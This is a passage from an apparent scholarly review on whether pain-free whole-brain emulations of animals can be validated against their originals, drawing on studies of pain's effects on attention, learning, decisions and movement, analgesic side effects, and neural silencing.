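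Hidden errors of this kind are harmless if the emulation stays pain-free and researchers use it only to study painless situations. They become serious if somebody later restores the pain or uses the emulation to predict what an injured animal will do. Every set of tests leaves something out, but here the safeguard prevents researchers from filling the gap by adding pain. If they had instead left out an emulated mouse's response to hawks, they could add a simulated hawk later.

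### Drift

A third difficulty is that removing pain changes what the emulation learns over time. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation will continue separately from the original person and be shaped by its own experiences. Every emulation that can learn will therefore drift from its original to some extent. One without pain will also fail to learn some of what the original would have learned, and it may unlearn what the original had learned from earlier pain.

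The shock example shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers put the pain-free emulation back in the original's box, with the original tone. It has inherited the memory of the shocks, so it starts by avoiding them on 80% of trials, and a test on the first day would find a perfect match with the original. But the shocks no longer hurt, and the ceiling is now 52%. At the same learning speed as before, its avoidance rate falls to 69% after one session, 62% after two and 58% after three.

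The change could then spread to other behaviour. A mouse that no longer avoids one half of the box spends more time there and learns different things. Its brain would drift away from the original's, even in circuits that have little to do with pain. It is unknown how quickly this would happen, and some drift would occur anyway because the emulation lives in different surroundings. The argument is incomplete without evidence that removing pain makes the drift substantially worse.

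Testing straight after the upload, as Linssen and Koene advise, would keep drift small, but early tests mostly measure what the original had already learned. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 also requires the full capacity to learn. Testing that capacity takes time, and meanwhile a pain-free emulation accumulates experiences that the original would not have had. An early pass may therefore be weak evidence about the same emulation months later.

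### From a difference to a failed validation

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that a pain-free emulation differs from its original, which is not enough to make validation impossible. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is still useful, because its owner can subtract the two kilograms. Similarly, if researchers knew R in the shock experiment to within five percentage points, they would know E to within five points too. The confounding problem defeats a test only when the uncertainty in R is large enough to hide an error that matters.

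Premise 4 therefore needs evidence that no available experiment gives a good enough estimate of R. This is hard to show because researchers can also remove pain from living animals. In the mouse experiments described in Stanford Medicine's *Neutralizing pain*, for example, researchers took away the unpleasantness of pain by disabling certain neurons in the amygdala, a region associated with emotion and fear. Comparing the emulation with such animals might show how much difference removing pain should make. Premise 4 might also hold for some tests, such as shock avoidance, but fail for others, such as maze running.

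The argument does not support the strongest reading of its conclusion, that researchers cannot validate anything about a pain-free emulation, because premise 2 is only that pain influences much of what researchers compare, not all of it. If the response of the emulation's visual neurons to moving stripes does not depend on pain, for instance, researchers can compare it with recordings from the original brain in the usual way. A defender could reply that an emulation has to reproduce the whole brain, so it fails if even one function is missing. That is correct by the strict definition, but the emulation failed that definition as soon as the researchers changed the model, and they can still test its visual system.

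The weakest reading is that removing pain makes validation take more work. This is hard to deny if premise 3 holds for even a few tests, because each affected test needs a further experiment to estimate R. Many of these experiments would use living animals, which emulated animals should eventually replace.

An intermediate claim is that researchers cannot validate the functions that depend on pain. This argument is most convincing for functions that run only when an animal is in pain, because even a perfect estimate of R would not help. A mouse with an injured paw guards it and keeps its weight off it. A pain-free emulation should do neither, but it would match that prediction even if its circuits for guarding a paw were badly wrong, because nothing would have activated them. Subtracting R can solve the confounding problem, but not the coverage problem.

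How much this middle claim matters depends on how many functions it covers. If pain only made mice limp and guard their wounds, researchers could list the untested behaviours and work around them. If pain also helps train the circuits a healthy mouse uses to judge risks and choose where to feed, the list would include much of what they wanted the emulation for.

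## How pain shapes attention, learning, decisions and movement

Most of what psychologists know about how pain affects thought comes from experiments in which healthy volunteers perform a task while researchers hurt them, usually with heat or electric shocks. But a mouse running a maze for food is not normally in pain, so removing its capacity for pain should change the run only if earlier pain still affects which way it turns.

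A momentary effect of pain lasts about as long as the pain, so researchers would notice its absence only if the original was in pain when they tested it. A stored trace is a memory or habit left by earlier pain, and the scan copies it with the rest of the brain. A developmental effect is pain's contribution to the brain's growth. An emulated adult inherits this effect in its wiring, so it would be missing only if researchers emulated a newborn animal and let it grow up without pain. People born unable to feel pain often have normal intelligence, so much of cognition can evidently develop without it.

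### Attention

*Pain Demands Attention* (Eccleston and Crombez, 1999) gives the standard account of how pain disrupts thinking. It defines attention as selecting one action over others. Pain interrupts whatever a person is doing and gives priority to escape, though the person still feels an urge to finish the interrupted task. The interruption is stronger when the pain is intense, new, unpredictable or threatening, and the difficulty of the task also matters. In one experiment the paper reviews, people with chronic pain did as well as pain-free people on a simple task with distracting numbers, but those with intense pain did markedly worse when the experimenter doubled the number of possible responses.

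Much of pain's interruption of attention passes quickly. In *The disruptive nature of pain*, Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues gave volunteers painful electrical stimuli and played tones 0.1 and 1.5 seconds after each stimulus began and one second after it ended. Pain disrupted performance while it lasted, especially just after it began.

The average effects of pain on response speed are small. *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?* (Gong, Fan and Luo, 2019) pooled eight studies of healthy people. Pain slowed responses by 9 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 4 to 14) on tasks that require staying alert for a target. It had no significant effect on tasks that require resolving a conflict, such as the Stroop test. But the confidence interval for the conflict tasks ran from 69 milliseconds faster to 60 milliseconds slower, so the two available studies could not rule out a large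 effect in either direction. One of those two studies found that pain slowed some participants and helped others, a difference that an average hides.

Gong and colleagues judged all eight studies to be at high risk of bias. The result for alertness is also weaker than its narrow interval suggests, because it combines seven comparisons from only two studies. Six of the seven appear to come from one study, which reported fast, middling and slow responses under both mild and moderate pain, so they are not independent results.

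Moore and colleagues (2012), in *The interruptive effect of pain on attention*, ran seven experiments, each with a different task. Each volunteer worked under painful heat, under harmless warmth and with no heat. Pain impaired performance on the N-back task, on switching between tasks and on dividing attention between two tasks. It did not impair the other four, which included the kind of alertness task on which Gong and colleagues found a slowing. The two results conflict on that task, but neither suggests that pain disrupts every kind of attention. The tasks that pain impaired in Moore's experiments were the complicated ones, which is consistent with the earlier finding about chronic pain.

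Pain also weakens memory for whatever a person sees while it lasts. Kaur, Bingel and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of experimental pain on episodic memory and its top-down modulation*, pooled eight studies with 247 healthy participants. The participants sorted pictures into living and non-living things, some of them while receiving a painful stimulus, and later took a surprise test in which they had to pick out those pictures from new ones. The measure of memory was

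d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where a hit is an old picture correctly called old, a false alarm is a new picture wrongly called old, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. The average was 1.12 for pictures seen without pain and 0.90 for pictures seen with it, a standardised difference of 0.70 (interval 0.15 to 1.29). That sounds large. For someone equally likely to make either kind of mistake, however, it means getting about 67% of the pictures right and not 71%. Sorting accuracy was 90% with or without pain.

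Forkmann, Dobischat and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *The impact of pain on memory*, a study of 173 people, including 59 with chronic back pain and 55 with chronic migraine. Painful shocks to the forehead or lower back lowered d′ by 0.16 to 0.18 on average and left sorting accuracy unchanged. The shocks also made people sort about 60 milliseconds faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pain simply slows thinking. They impaired memory no more in patients than in healthy participants.

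The participants in this study also took a battery of standard cognitive tests without the shocks, and those results are more relevant to validation. Most of the patients had been in pain for more than five years, and 81% of those with back pain and 60% of those with migraine were in pain when the session began. Yet the three groups differed on only two of 17 measures, verbal flexibility and divided attention, and chance would produce about one such difference. Linssen and Koene's battery for human emulations contains many tests of this sort, so if the original had chronic back pain, an emulation without the pain might score about the same. The evidence is indirect, because many of the patients took medication and may have learned to work around their pain. The study also compared different people, so it cannot show what would happen to one patient whose pain suddenly stopped.

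People can score equally well on a test while their brain activity differs. In *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning*, Gubler, Zubler and Troche (2024) gave 98 women a set of pattern puzzles. All the women did the first half without pain. During the second half, 51 felt painful heat on their forearms and 47 felt pleasant warmth. The two groups did equally well. The researchers also used scalp electrodes to record a brain rhythm of 10 to 12 cycles a second that normally weakens when someone concentrates. It weakened less in the women in pain. Gubler and colleagues think pain left less attention for the puzzles, but still enough to solve them equally well. If the original person was in pain during such a recording, a pain-free emulation could match their answers and still fail the comparison of brain activity.

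These are all effects of present pain, but people also learn to attend to signs that pain is coming. The meta-analysis *Attentional bias to pain-related information* reports that signals of impending pain drew healthy volunteers' attention, with a medium effect size of 0.68. Four of the five studies of spatial attention in Gong and colleagues' review used cues of this kind. People responded 8 milliseconds faster to a target that appeared where such a cue had been. *The association between pain related cognitive biases* (2025) reports that cues for pain slow responses on a 2-back memory task.

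Expecting pain can impair performance even when the pain never arrives. Eccleston and Crombez describe an experiment in which students had to tell tones apart while receiving weak electrical stimuli. Performance dropped more in the half who had been warned that very painful stimuli might follow at random, although both groups felt the same tingle. In Sinke, Schmidt and colleagues' *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* (2015), 34 volunteers looked for letters in a rapid stream during heat pain lasting either 2 or 18 seconds. They did worse in the session with long pain, even on the trials without pain.

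If a mouse had learned to fear a tone before it was emulated, the emulation would probably be distracted by the tone at first, as the original was. Without pain, it could not learn to fear a new tone in the same way. Its attention should hardly change in a quiet maze with no cue for pain.

### Learning

Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, argues that pain's core function is to direct behaviour away from harm, in the long term as well as at the moment of injury. The argument treats pain as a punishment in reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, V is the outcome that the animal expects from a place or action, r is the outcome it gets, and α is its speed of learning. After each trial,

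V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Suppose a mouse gets a shock each time it enters a certain corner. The shock counts as r = −1, α is 0.3, and V starts at 0 because the mouse expects nothing at first.

- After the first shock, V = 0 + 0.3(−1 − 0) = −0.3.
- After the second, V = −0.3 + 0.3(−1 + 0.3) = −0.51.
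- After the third, V = −0.51 + 0.3(−1 + 0.51) = −0.657.

The mouse learns less from each shock than from the one before, because each is less of a surprise. For an emulation that feels no pain and has no other reason to dislike the shock, r is 0. Every prediction error is then zero, V stays at zero, and the emulation never learns to avoid the corner. If the jolt still startled the emulation, r would be between 0 and −1. Researchers use rules of this form. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* describes software that reads a volunteer's brain activity, counts signs of strong pain as negative reward, and uses the updated values to choose the next stimulus.

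Under the same rule, an emulation scanned after the third shock inherits V = −0.657 and avoids the corner as the original did. If both enter the corner again, the original's prediction error is −1 + 0.657 = −0.343, because the shock is slightly worse than expected. The emulation's error is 0 + 0.657 = +0.657, because the expected pain does not come. The absence of expected pain is also a teaching signal, according to *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*. Brain activity that tracks these errors could therefore differ between the emulation and the original on the first trial, before their behaviour does.

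After three painless visits, the inherited value shrinks to −0.657 × 0.7³, or about −0.225. This unlearning causes the drift in the shock-box example, but it happens only when the mouse enters the corner. If the mouse enters on only one occasion in ten, three visits will take about 30 occasions, and if it never enters, it will never learn that the corner no longer hurts. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computational models, describes a similar hypothesis that patients who protect an injured back may never make the movement that would show it has healed, and so may go on believing it is injured. A pain-free emulation could likewise keep an old fear for a long time if it can avoid what it fears.

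Some of the best evidence for premise 3, that removing pain changes behaviour, comes from neurons in the brainstem's parabrachial nucleus that contain the molecule calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP). These neurons send signals to the amygdala and other parts of the forebrain. They respond to shocks, pinches and painful heat, but also to chemicals that cause nausea, and *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* describes them as a proposed universal danger sensor. *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that inactivating them weakens both a mouse's immediate reactions to pain and its memory of threats.

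*A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* reports an experiment that used a toxin to block the output of these neurons in ten mice, with 13 others as controls. The threat was a looming shape, which frightens mice without hurting them. The treated mice still reacted defensively to the shape itself, but they were worse at learning to fear the situation in which it had appeared and at retrieving the memory later. Before the training, the two groups had behaved alike in an open box, a standard test of movement and anxiety.

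The open-box result only weakly supports the view that ordinary behaviour survives the loss of these neurons. The published statistic implies that the groups differed in distance moved by about 0.6 standard deviations. With 23 mice, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Researchers would need a much better estimate to subtract the effect of pain removal from an emulation's score.

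The finding about retrieval suggests that a pain-free emulation may not show all of its original's fears. A scan might copy a fearful memory perfectly, but if the emulation needs the silenced neurons to retrieve it, the emulation will behave from the first run as though it had forgotten. Silencing the nociceptors should leave old fears intact for a while, but silencing CGRP neurons may not. The damage also extends beyond fear of painful things, since the looming shape never hurt the mice.

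Mice can still defend themselves in some ways without parabrachial CGRP neurons, but perhaps not in all. Pyeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) chased mice with a predator-like robot and concluded that these neurons help to control active defence as well as freezing (*Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*).

Damage further up the pain pathway separates learning from reflexes more clearly. Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001), in *The affective component of pain in rodents*, destroyed neurons in the front part of rats' anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with the unpleasantness of pain. They then injected an irritant into a paw while each rat was in one compartment of a box. The rats lifted and licked the paw as much as before, but they avoided the compartment less afterwards. An emulation that lacked only pain affect might show the same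 pattern. If so, researchers could detect the difference by testing where it went the next day, but not by testing its paw movements.

### Decisions

A learned fear is one of several things that an animal weighs when it chooses. Talmi and colleagues (2009), in *How humans integrate the prospects of pain and reward during choice*, compared two ways in which people might combine money with the prospect of pain. In simplified form, with M for the money, P for the pain, and k and c for how strongly pain counts, the value of an option could be

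U = M − kP

or

U = M(1 − cP) − kP

The first formula subtracts a fixed amount for the pain. In the second, pain also makes the money matter less. The formulas make different predictions when two options involve the same pain. If one option pays £6, the other pays £4, and both come with a shock of P = 1, the shock cancels out in the first formula and the better option leads by £2. In the second formula, with c = 0.5, the lead shrinks to £1, and a person whose choices are somewhat random will pick the worse option more often. The volunteers' choices fitted the second formula, and the brain's signals of expected reward were weaker when an option mixed reward with pain.

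This makes the effect of removing pain harder to predict. If the brain simply subtracted pain from reward, researchers could expect a pain-free emulation to choose differently from its original only when the options differed in pain. If pain makes rewards less appealing, the two will also differ when every option hurts equally. Talmi's result applies only to choices that involve pain, so it gives no reason to expect a change when somebody without pain chooses between £6 and £4.

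The more recent *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes simulations of how fear of harm affects exploration. A learning program was given an automatic tendency to withdraw from whatever predicted pain. This made learning safer, but the program collected rewards less efficiently. The best compromise seemed to be to rely more on automatic withdrawal when the situation was uncertain, and the researchers then tested this on people. An animal emulated without pain would lack the signal that trains this caution. It might explore more and find food faster, but also be injured more often. Under the correspondence rule, the faster foraging would count against the emulation.

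Stored traces of pain matter more in decisions than in the attention experiments. Suppose a healthy mouse can feed at a thorny bush, where the food is worth 1.0, or in open grass, where it is worth 0.6. After three encounters with the thorns, the mouse has learned a penalty of 0.657 for the bush, which lowers the bush's value to 0.343, so it feeds in the grass. Earlier pain determines this choice, even though the mouse feels none while choosing. A pain-free emulation scanned at this point would also choose the grass. One painless visit to the bush would reduce the penalty to 0.460, and the grass would still be better. A second would reduce it to 0.322, raising the bush's value to 0.678, and the emulation would switch to the bush. A pain-free emulation placed in a new meadow would never learn to prefer the grass.

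Premise 2 is plausible for foraging, but nobody has measured how often healthy animals face choices like this. In the experiments on pain and reward, researchers deliver pain or signal that it is coming. The results show that pain can change a choice, but they don't measure how many of a mouse's daily choices depend on pain it felt weeks before. Mice also avoid places because of predators, cold and bad food, and they might avoid most dangerous places for those reasons alone.

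### Movement

Silencing the nociceptors would eliminate withdrawal reflexes, such as pulling a limb away from something hot. The rats with cingulate damage still lifted and licked their paws, which suggests that an emulation without pain affect would keep many immediate reactions.

Longer-lasting pain changes how muscles share work. *Bite through pain*, a 2026 study of the jaw, summarises the competing theories. Older theories held that pain raises or lowers the activity of each muscle as a whole. In 2011, Hodges and Tucker proposed that pain redistributes activity within and between muscles, in ways that differ between people and tasks. In *Experimental Muscle Pain Impairs the Synergistic Modular Control of Neck Muscles*, for example, activity fell in the painful neck muscle, while activity in other muscles rose in some people and fell in others. *Motor Adaptations to Pain during a Bilateral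 Plantarflexion Task* (Hug, Hodges and colleagues, 2016) found that people asked to push with both feet typically shift some of the load to the leg that does not hurt.

Later tests have supported the general idea better than any particular pattern. *The Effect of Experimentally Induced Pain*, a meta-analysis, covers 29 experiments that caused pain in the neck, shoulder or face, nearly all by injecting salt solution. Muscle activity fell in some cases and did not change in others, and the effects on movement were inconsistent. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution*, a meta-analysis from 2025, found that people with chronic low back pain used different regions of their muscles than healthy people did, but the result did not hold up in a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. The purpose of the changes is also uncertain.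 Bergin, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *“Taking action” to reduce pain*, question the usual assumption that people move differently because doing so reduces the signals from the painful tissue.

Results from the brain are also inconsistent. Researchers measure how readily the motor cortex can drive a muscle by applying a magnetic pulse to the scalp and recording the size of the resulting twitch. *Effect of Cutaneous Heat Pain on Corticospinal Excitability of the Tibialis Anterior* cites seven studies in which pain made the twitch smaller, three in which pain made it larger and four in which pain had no effect. The same paper reports that pain disrupts the learning of new movements in some experiments and improves it in others. The reduction in twitch size may not be specific to pain. Winther, Arendt-Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental acute muscle pain and itch induce similar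 inhibitory effects*, found that itching reduced it similarly.

This disagreement makes the confounding problem worse for an emulation of an injured animal. Suppose the original limped and its motor cortex was hard to excite, while the pain-free emulation walks normally and its motor cortex is easier to excite. Researchers cannot tell from the published experiments how much of the difference in excitability to expect from the missing pain, or even its direction. Measurements on other animals would also be an uncertain guide to this one, because the redistribution varies between individuals. Equal motor scores can also hide a difference in effort. O'Malley, who tested the handgrip of 40 young adults in a study published in 2026, notes that people in pain may keep up their performance by trying harder.

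These problems arise when something hurts or is healing. Few of the experiments look at people or animals that have fully recovered, and they give little reason to expect a healthy mouse to walk differently because it once had a sore paw. But old injuries can leave lasting habits. *Pain-Induced changes in corticospinal excitability are associated with adaptive changes* (2026) points out that changes that protect a painful muscle at first can later contribute to chronic movement problems. An emulation would inherit such a habit and might lose it with practice.

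### Recovery from injury

The effects of an injury during healing are hard to classify as either momentary effects or stored traces. An injured animal may be less active and more anxious until it recovers, even when nothing is touching the wound. Seymour, Crook and Chen explain this as a control problem. The brain has to keep the animal safe until the tissue heals, and pain helps it do so. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour turn this idea into a working model in *Homeostasis after injury*. The brain in their model cannot observe the injury directly, so it estimates how bad the injury is from the available signals and uses the estimate to decide when the animal should rest, explore or test the injured part.

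In such a model, pain affects more than limping. An animal that estimates its injury to be serious will explore less, so it will score differently in an open box, find less food and learn less about its surroundings. This could affect validation even when researchers consider the original mouse healthy. Recording from many neurons in a mouse usually requires surgery on its skull. If researchers begin recording before the wound has healed, the reference data will describe a mouse that is still recovering. A pain-free emulation could then be more active than the original. Waiting until the mouse has healed would remove most of this difference with little extra effort.

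### Which tests would change

The experiments suggest that we should expect different results from different tests, as the table below shows. These predictions are inferences from research on people and animals, since nobody has an emulation to test, and we assume that the emulation is accurate apart from the missing pain.

| Test | What pain contributes in the original | Expected effect of removing pain |
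|---|---|---|
| Responses of visual neurons to moving patterns | Nothing, if the animal is comfortable | Little or none |
| N-back, Stroop or reasoning tests in a person without pain | Nothing | Little or none |
| The same tests in a person with chronic pain | Some distraction, mainly on complex tasks | Small change in scores, perhaps a larger one in brain activity |
| Walking or fine movement in a healthy animal | At most, old habits | Little |
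| Exploring an open box, or running a maze for food | Memories of earlier pain, if the place resembles one that hurt | Little at first, perhaps more as old fears fade |
| Learning to fear a tone or avoid a place because of a shock | The teaching signal | Large |
| Choosing between food and avoiding pain | A cost, and perhaps a weaker appetite for the food | Large |
| Movement and activity after an injury | Guarding, rest and altered use of muscles | Large, with an uncertain direction for some measures |

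On this evidence, premise 2 is too broad if it means that pain influences most tests all the time. Pain's momentary effects on attention are small and mostly absent when the original is comfortable. The premise is strongest for learning, because a single painful event can change what an animal does long after the pain has stopped. Experiments also show that interfering with the pain pathway impairs such learning.

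The problem may be smaller in an animal's life than laboratory research suggests. *Pain, decisions, and actions* points out that studies of associative learning rely heavily on pain because it motivates animals dependably. A pain-free emulation would therefore fail many tests in a battery built from standard laboratory methods. Some of these tests could use reward instead. A mouse can learn that a tone predicts sugar, just as it can learn that a tone predicts a shock, and the rule for updating V is the same with r = +1. Success with sugar would show that the emulation can learn from reward, but not that its circuits for learning from pain are right, since avoiding harm and seeking food rely on partly different parts of the brain.

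The small effects in the table also depend on removing only pain. The mice with blocked CGRP neurons became worse at learning about a threat that didn't hurt them, so a poorly chosen target could change the results of tests that don't involve pain.

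## What painkillers and silencing change besides pain

### Painkillers in animal laboratories

Animal laboratories already face a version of this problem, because a painkiller given to a mouse after surgery may change what the experiment measures. *Ethical and IACUC Considerations Regarding Analgesia and Pain Management in Laboratory Rodents* (Carbone, 2019) reports that this worry leads scientists to ask for permission to leave pain untreated. In the Canadian interviews reported in *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science*, over half of the scientists feared that pain relief would interfere with their experiments, but none of the veterinarians did. One pain scientist described the work of controlling experimental variables and complained about being asked to add another.

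The scientists have some reason to worry. Opioids can slow an animal's breathing and cause nausea and constipation. Morphine and fentanyl also suppress the immune system. Some anti-inflammatory drugs increase bleeding.

*GrimACE* (Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) compared two treatments in mice that had just had optical fibres implanted in their brains. Eight mice received the anti-inflammatory meloxicam, and seven received meloxicam with the opioid buprenorphine. The two treatments controlled pain comparably overall, but the mice on both drugs moved more four hours after surgery and weighed about 5% less over the next three days. Opioids are well known to make mice hyperactive, which could explain the extra movement. Some of it could also reflect better pain relief, since automated scoring of the animals' faces found less pain in the opioid group at four hours.

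Giving the drugs to healthy animals separates these explanations, because there is no pain to relieve. In *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model*, healthy mice temporarily lost weight when they started taking metamizole or tramadol, and tramadol also made them burrow less. Mice in pain burrow less too, so a mouse on tramadol can appear to be in pain when it isn't. The anti-inflammatory carprofen, by contrast, did not change burrowing in *Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles*.

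The side effects also vary between species. Buprenorphine seemed to sedate guinea pigs in *Evaluation of Using Behavioural Changes to Assess Post-Operative Pain*, but it made Sturman's mice more active. *Comparative Effects of Vasectomy Surgery and Buprenorphine Treatment on Faecal Corticosterone Concentrations* found that, in mice recovering from vasectomy, buprenorphine distorted measures of general activity more than specific signs of pain. This is a problem for validation because most tests in a battery measure general behaviour.

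Withholding painkillers also distorts the data. *Pain and Laboratory Animals* lists immune function, feeding, social behaviour and metabolism among the things that untreated surgical pain can alter. In *Tumor-infiltrating nerves functionally alter brain circuits and modulate behavior*, mice with tumours ran less on their wheels as the disease progressed, and the decline was steeper in mice given no painkillers than in those given carprofen or buprenorphine. The drugs did not fully restore the mice's behaviour, so the tumours affected more than pain.

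The size of the distortion depends on what researchers measure, so a drug can distort a study of appetite without distorting one of fracture healing. *A buprenorphine depot formulation provides effective sustained post-surgical analgesia for 72 h* followed mice after anaesthesia and pain relief alone, and then after the same treatment plus a surgical cut through the thigh bone. The mice lost weight both times, so the broken bone can't explain all of the loss. The slow-release opioid had no side effects on bone healing.

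### How the rules settle the dispute

Article 14 of the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) requires researchers to use anaesthesia and keep pain to a minimum unless this is inappropriate. When deciding whether to use anaesthesia, they may consider whether it is incompatible with the purpose of the procedure, but they may not inflict serious injuries that could cause severe pain without it. In the United States, researchers can withhold painkillers for scientific reasons. For species regulated by the Department of Agriculture, UCLA's *ARC Policy* requires its researchers to list the animals in a special category for unrelieved pain.

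*Pain in Laboratory Animals* argues that some pain relief should always be required after surgery. It points out that anaesthetics also have wide and lasting effects on an animal, yet hardly anyone permits surgery without them. Researchers standardise the anaesthetic, use control animals, and accept the remaining distortion. *Applying refinement to the use of mice and rats* adds that clinical trials rarely exclude people who take painkillers, so human data contain the same distortion.

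*The IMPROVE Guidelines*, which cover animal models of stroke, recommend giving pain relief to both the test and control groups. The painkiller buprenorphine can affect how much brain tissue a stroke destroys, but if every animal receives it, the drug alone should not create a difference between the groups. It could still interact with the treatment under test. But when researchers compare a drugged emulation with an undrugged original, all the drug's side effects become part of the difference between them.

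The effect of pain removal, R in the equation D = R + E, therefore has two parts. If L is the effect of losing pain and S is the side effect of the method,

D = L + S + E

In the shock-box example, losing pain lowered the avoidance rate by 28 percentage points, from 80% to 52%. Suppose a simulated opioid also makes the mouse restless, so it crosses to the safe half by chance more often and S is +10. A perfect model would score 62%. Researchers who had allowed only for L would mistake the extra 10 points for an error in the model.

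Data from the original brain may also contain drug effects, since researchers often have to open the skull to record from a mouse's brain. *Reporting animal research* asks scientists to describe their pain relief and explain any decision to withhold it. But *Refinement of the motorised laminectomy-assisted rat spinal cord injury model* cites a review in which 74.8% of rodent skull surgery studies in 2019 did not report anaesthesia and analgesia. A team validating an emulation against published recordings may not know whether the animals were on painkillers.

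### Sudden silence in rats and songbirds

Silencing neurons avoids the chemical side effects of drugs, but other cells that rely on signals from the silenced neurons may then not function properly. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how large this effect can be.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. In an earlier experiment, trained rats had kept this skill after researchers destroyed their motor cortex, so the skill must be stored elsewhere. The team then injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in a much smaller part of the motor cortex. The rats' paw movements became disordered and they rarely got the timing right. After larger injections, two of them managed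 only a few single presses and earned no water. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose, and ten days later it performed as well as before. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill.

The team used zebra finches to find out why. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. The team destroyed Nif in five birds, which began singing again two days later with much the same songs as before. In five others, the team silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their sounds were variable and unstructured, like a young bird's first attempts. Adult finches make similar sounds after losing HVC. Injecting the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not explain the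 result.

The birds without Nif had not sung for two days, so a brief disruption could have gone unnoticed. To look for one, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four of 11 birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity collapsed immediately and recovered over the next several hours. These birds started singing again after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Much of the recovery in the pattern of that activity happened overnight, so the birds did not have to practise.

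Otchy and colleagues think that HVC recovered because neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity near its usual level, a process called homeostasis. They modelled HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, and activity slowed down or stopped partway along the chain. Activity recovered once the neurons could adjust their excitability. The real songs had slowed down and broken off early before recovering, as the model predicted. Other mechanisms could have contributed, and the explanation is less certain for the rats, because nobody had identified the circuits that store their skill.

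The team calls an input like Nif's permissive, meaning that HVC normally relies on it to keep working but does not get the song from it. An instructive input supplies information that the circuit cannot get elsewhere.

### What this means for a silenced emulation

Switching off pain neurons in an emulation would at first resemble the muscimol injections. The scanned brain had adjusted to signals from those neurons, and the simulation would lack those signals from the first step onward. Deleting the pain neurons or holding them silent would have the same effect on the cells downstream. Later effects would depend on whether the model's neurons can adjust.

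A neuron might need its inputs to raise its voltage by 15 millivolts before it fires. If it receives 11 from its own circuit and 5 from pain neurons that are active even when nothing hurts, the total is 16 and it fires. When researchers silence the pain neurons, the total falls to 11 and the neuron stops. If its threshold can fall by one millivolt a day, it will fire again after four days. But the simplest spiking models have fixed thresholds, so a side effect that lasts a few days in a finch would be permanent in an emulation that uses one of these models.

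A model with realistic homeostasis should recover from these side effects, but researchers would have to wait. Linssen and Koene advise testing immediately after the upload, to keep drift small, but the side effects would then be at their worst. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review centred on the auditory cortex, reports that the most severe impairments often come soon after inactivation. The wait could also be long. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in a song circuit of zebra finches, which severely disrupted the birds' song for about two months. The song then recovered precisely, but the brain activity recovered only in part. An emulation in that condition would pass a test of behaviour but fail a comparison of internal activity.

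Some functions may not return. According to *Methods matter*, primates have only temporary difficulty after losing either of two brain areas involved in moving the eyes, but lasting difficulty after losing both. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that behaviour can also return because another area has taken over. An emulation that recovered this way would behave like the original, but for different reasons.

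Homeostasis also complicates the plan to suppress pain reversibly and compare the same emulation with and without it. Once the neuron in the example has lowered its threshold to 11 millivolts, switching the pain neurons back on gives it 16 millivolts, which is 5 more than it needs, compared with 1 more before pain was suppressed. It may then fire too readily, and the emulation with pain restored would no longer match the scan.

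Researchers could reduce these effects by replacing the silenced neurons' output with a recording of their ordinary, pain-free activity. This should work well for permissive inputs, because the cells downstream mostly need the usual level of stimulation, but less well for instructive ones, because a recording can't respond to what the animal is doing. Researchers would also have to record those neurons in the original brain before the scan.

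### What a simulated drug needs

Simulating an opioid takes four steps:

1. **Locate the receptors.** The modeller needs to know which neurons carry opioid receptors, how many they have, and whether these sit on the cell body or on the terminals that release transmitter.
2. **Calculate the binding.** In the simplest case, the fraction of receptors that the drug occupies is C/(C + K), where C is its local concentration and K is the concentration that fills half of them. If C equals K, the drug occupies 50%. Doubling the dose raises this only to 67%, and ten times the dose to 91%.
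3. **Convert binding into effects on the cell.** Opioids open potassium channels, which makes a neuron harder to excite. On the terminals they reduce the entry of calcium, so each spike releases less transmitter. The model needs both kinds of channel, and a rule for how strongly a given level of binding affects them.
4. **Run the network.** The affected neurons change the activity of others, sometimes in the opposite direction. If the drug quiets an inhibitory neuron, the cells that it normally restrains become more active.

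A model of long-term use also has to include tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated doses. Modelling effects on breathing or digestion requires a sufficiently detailed simulated body.

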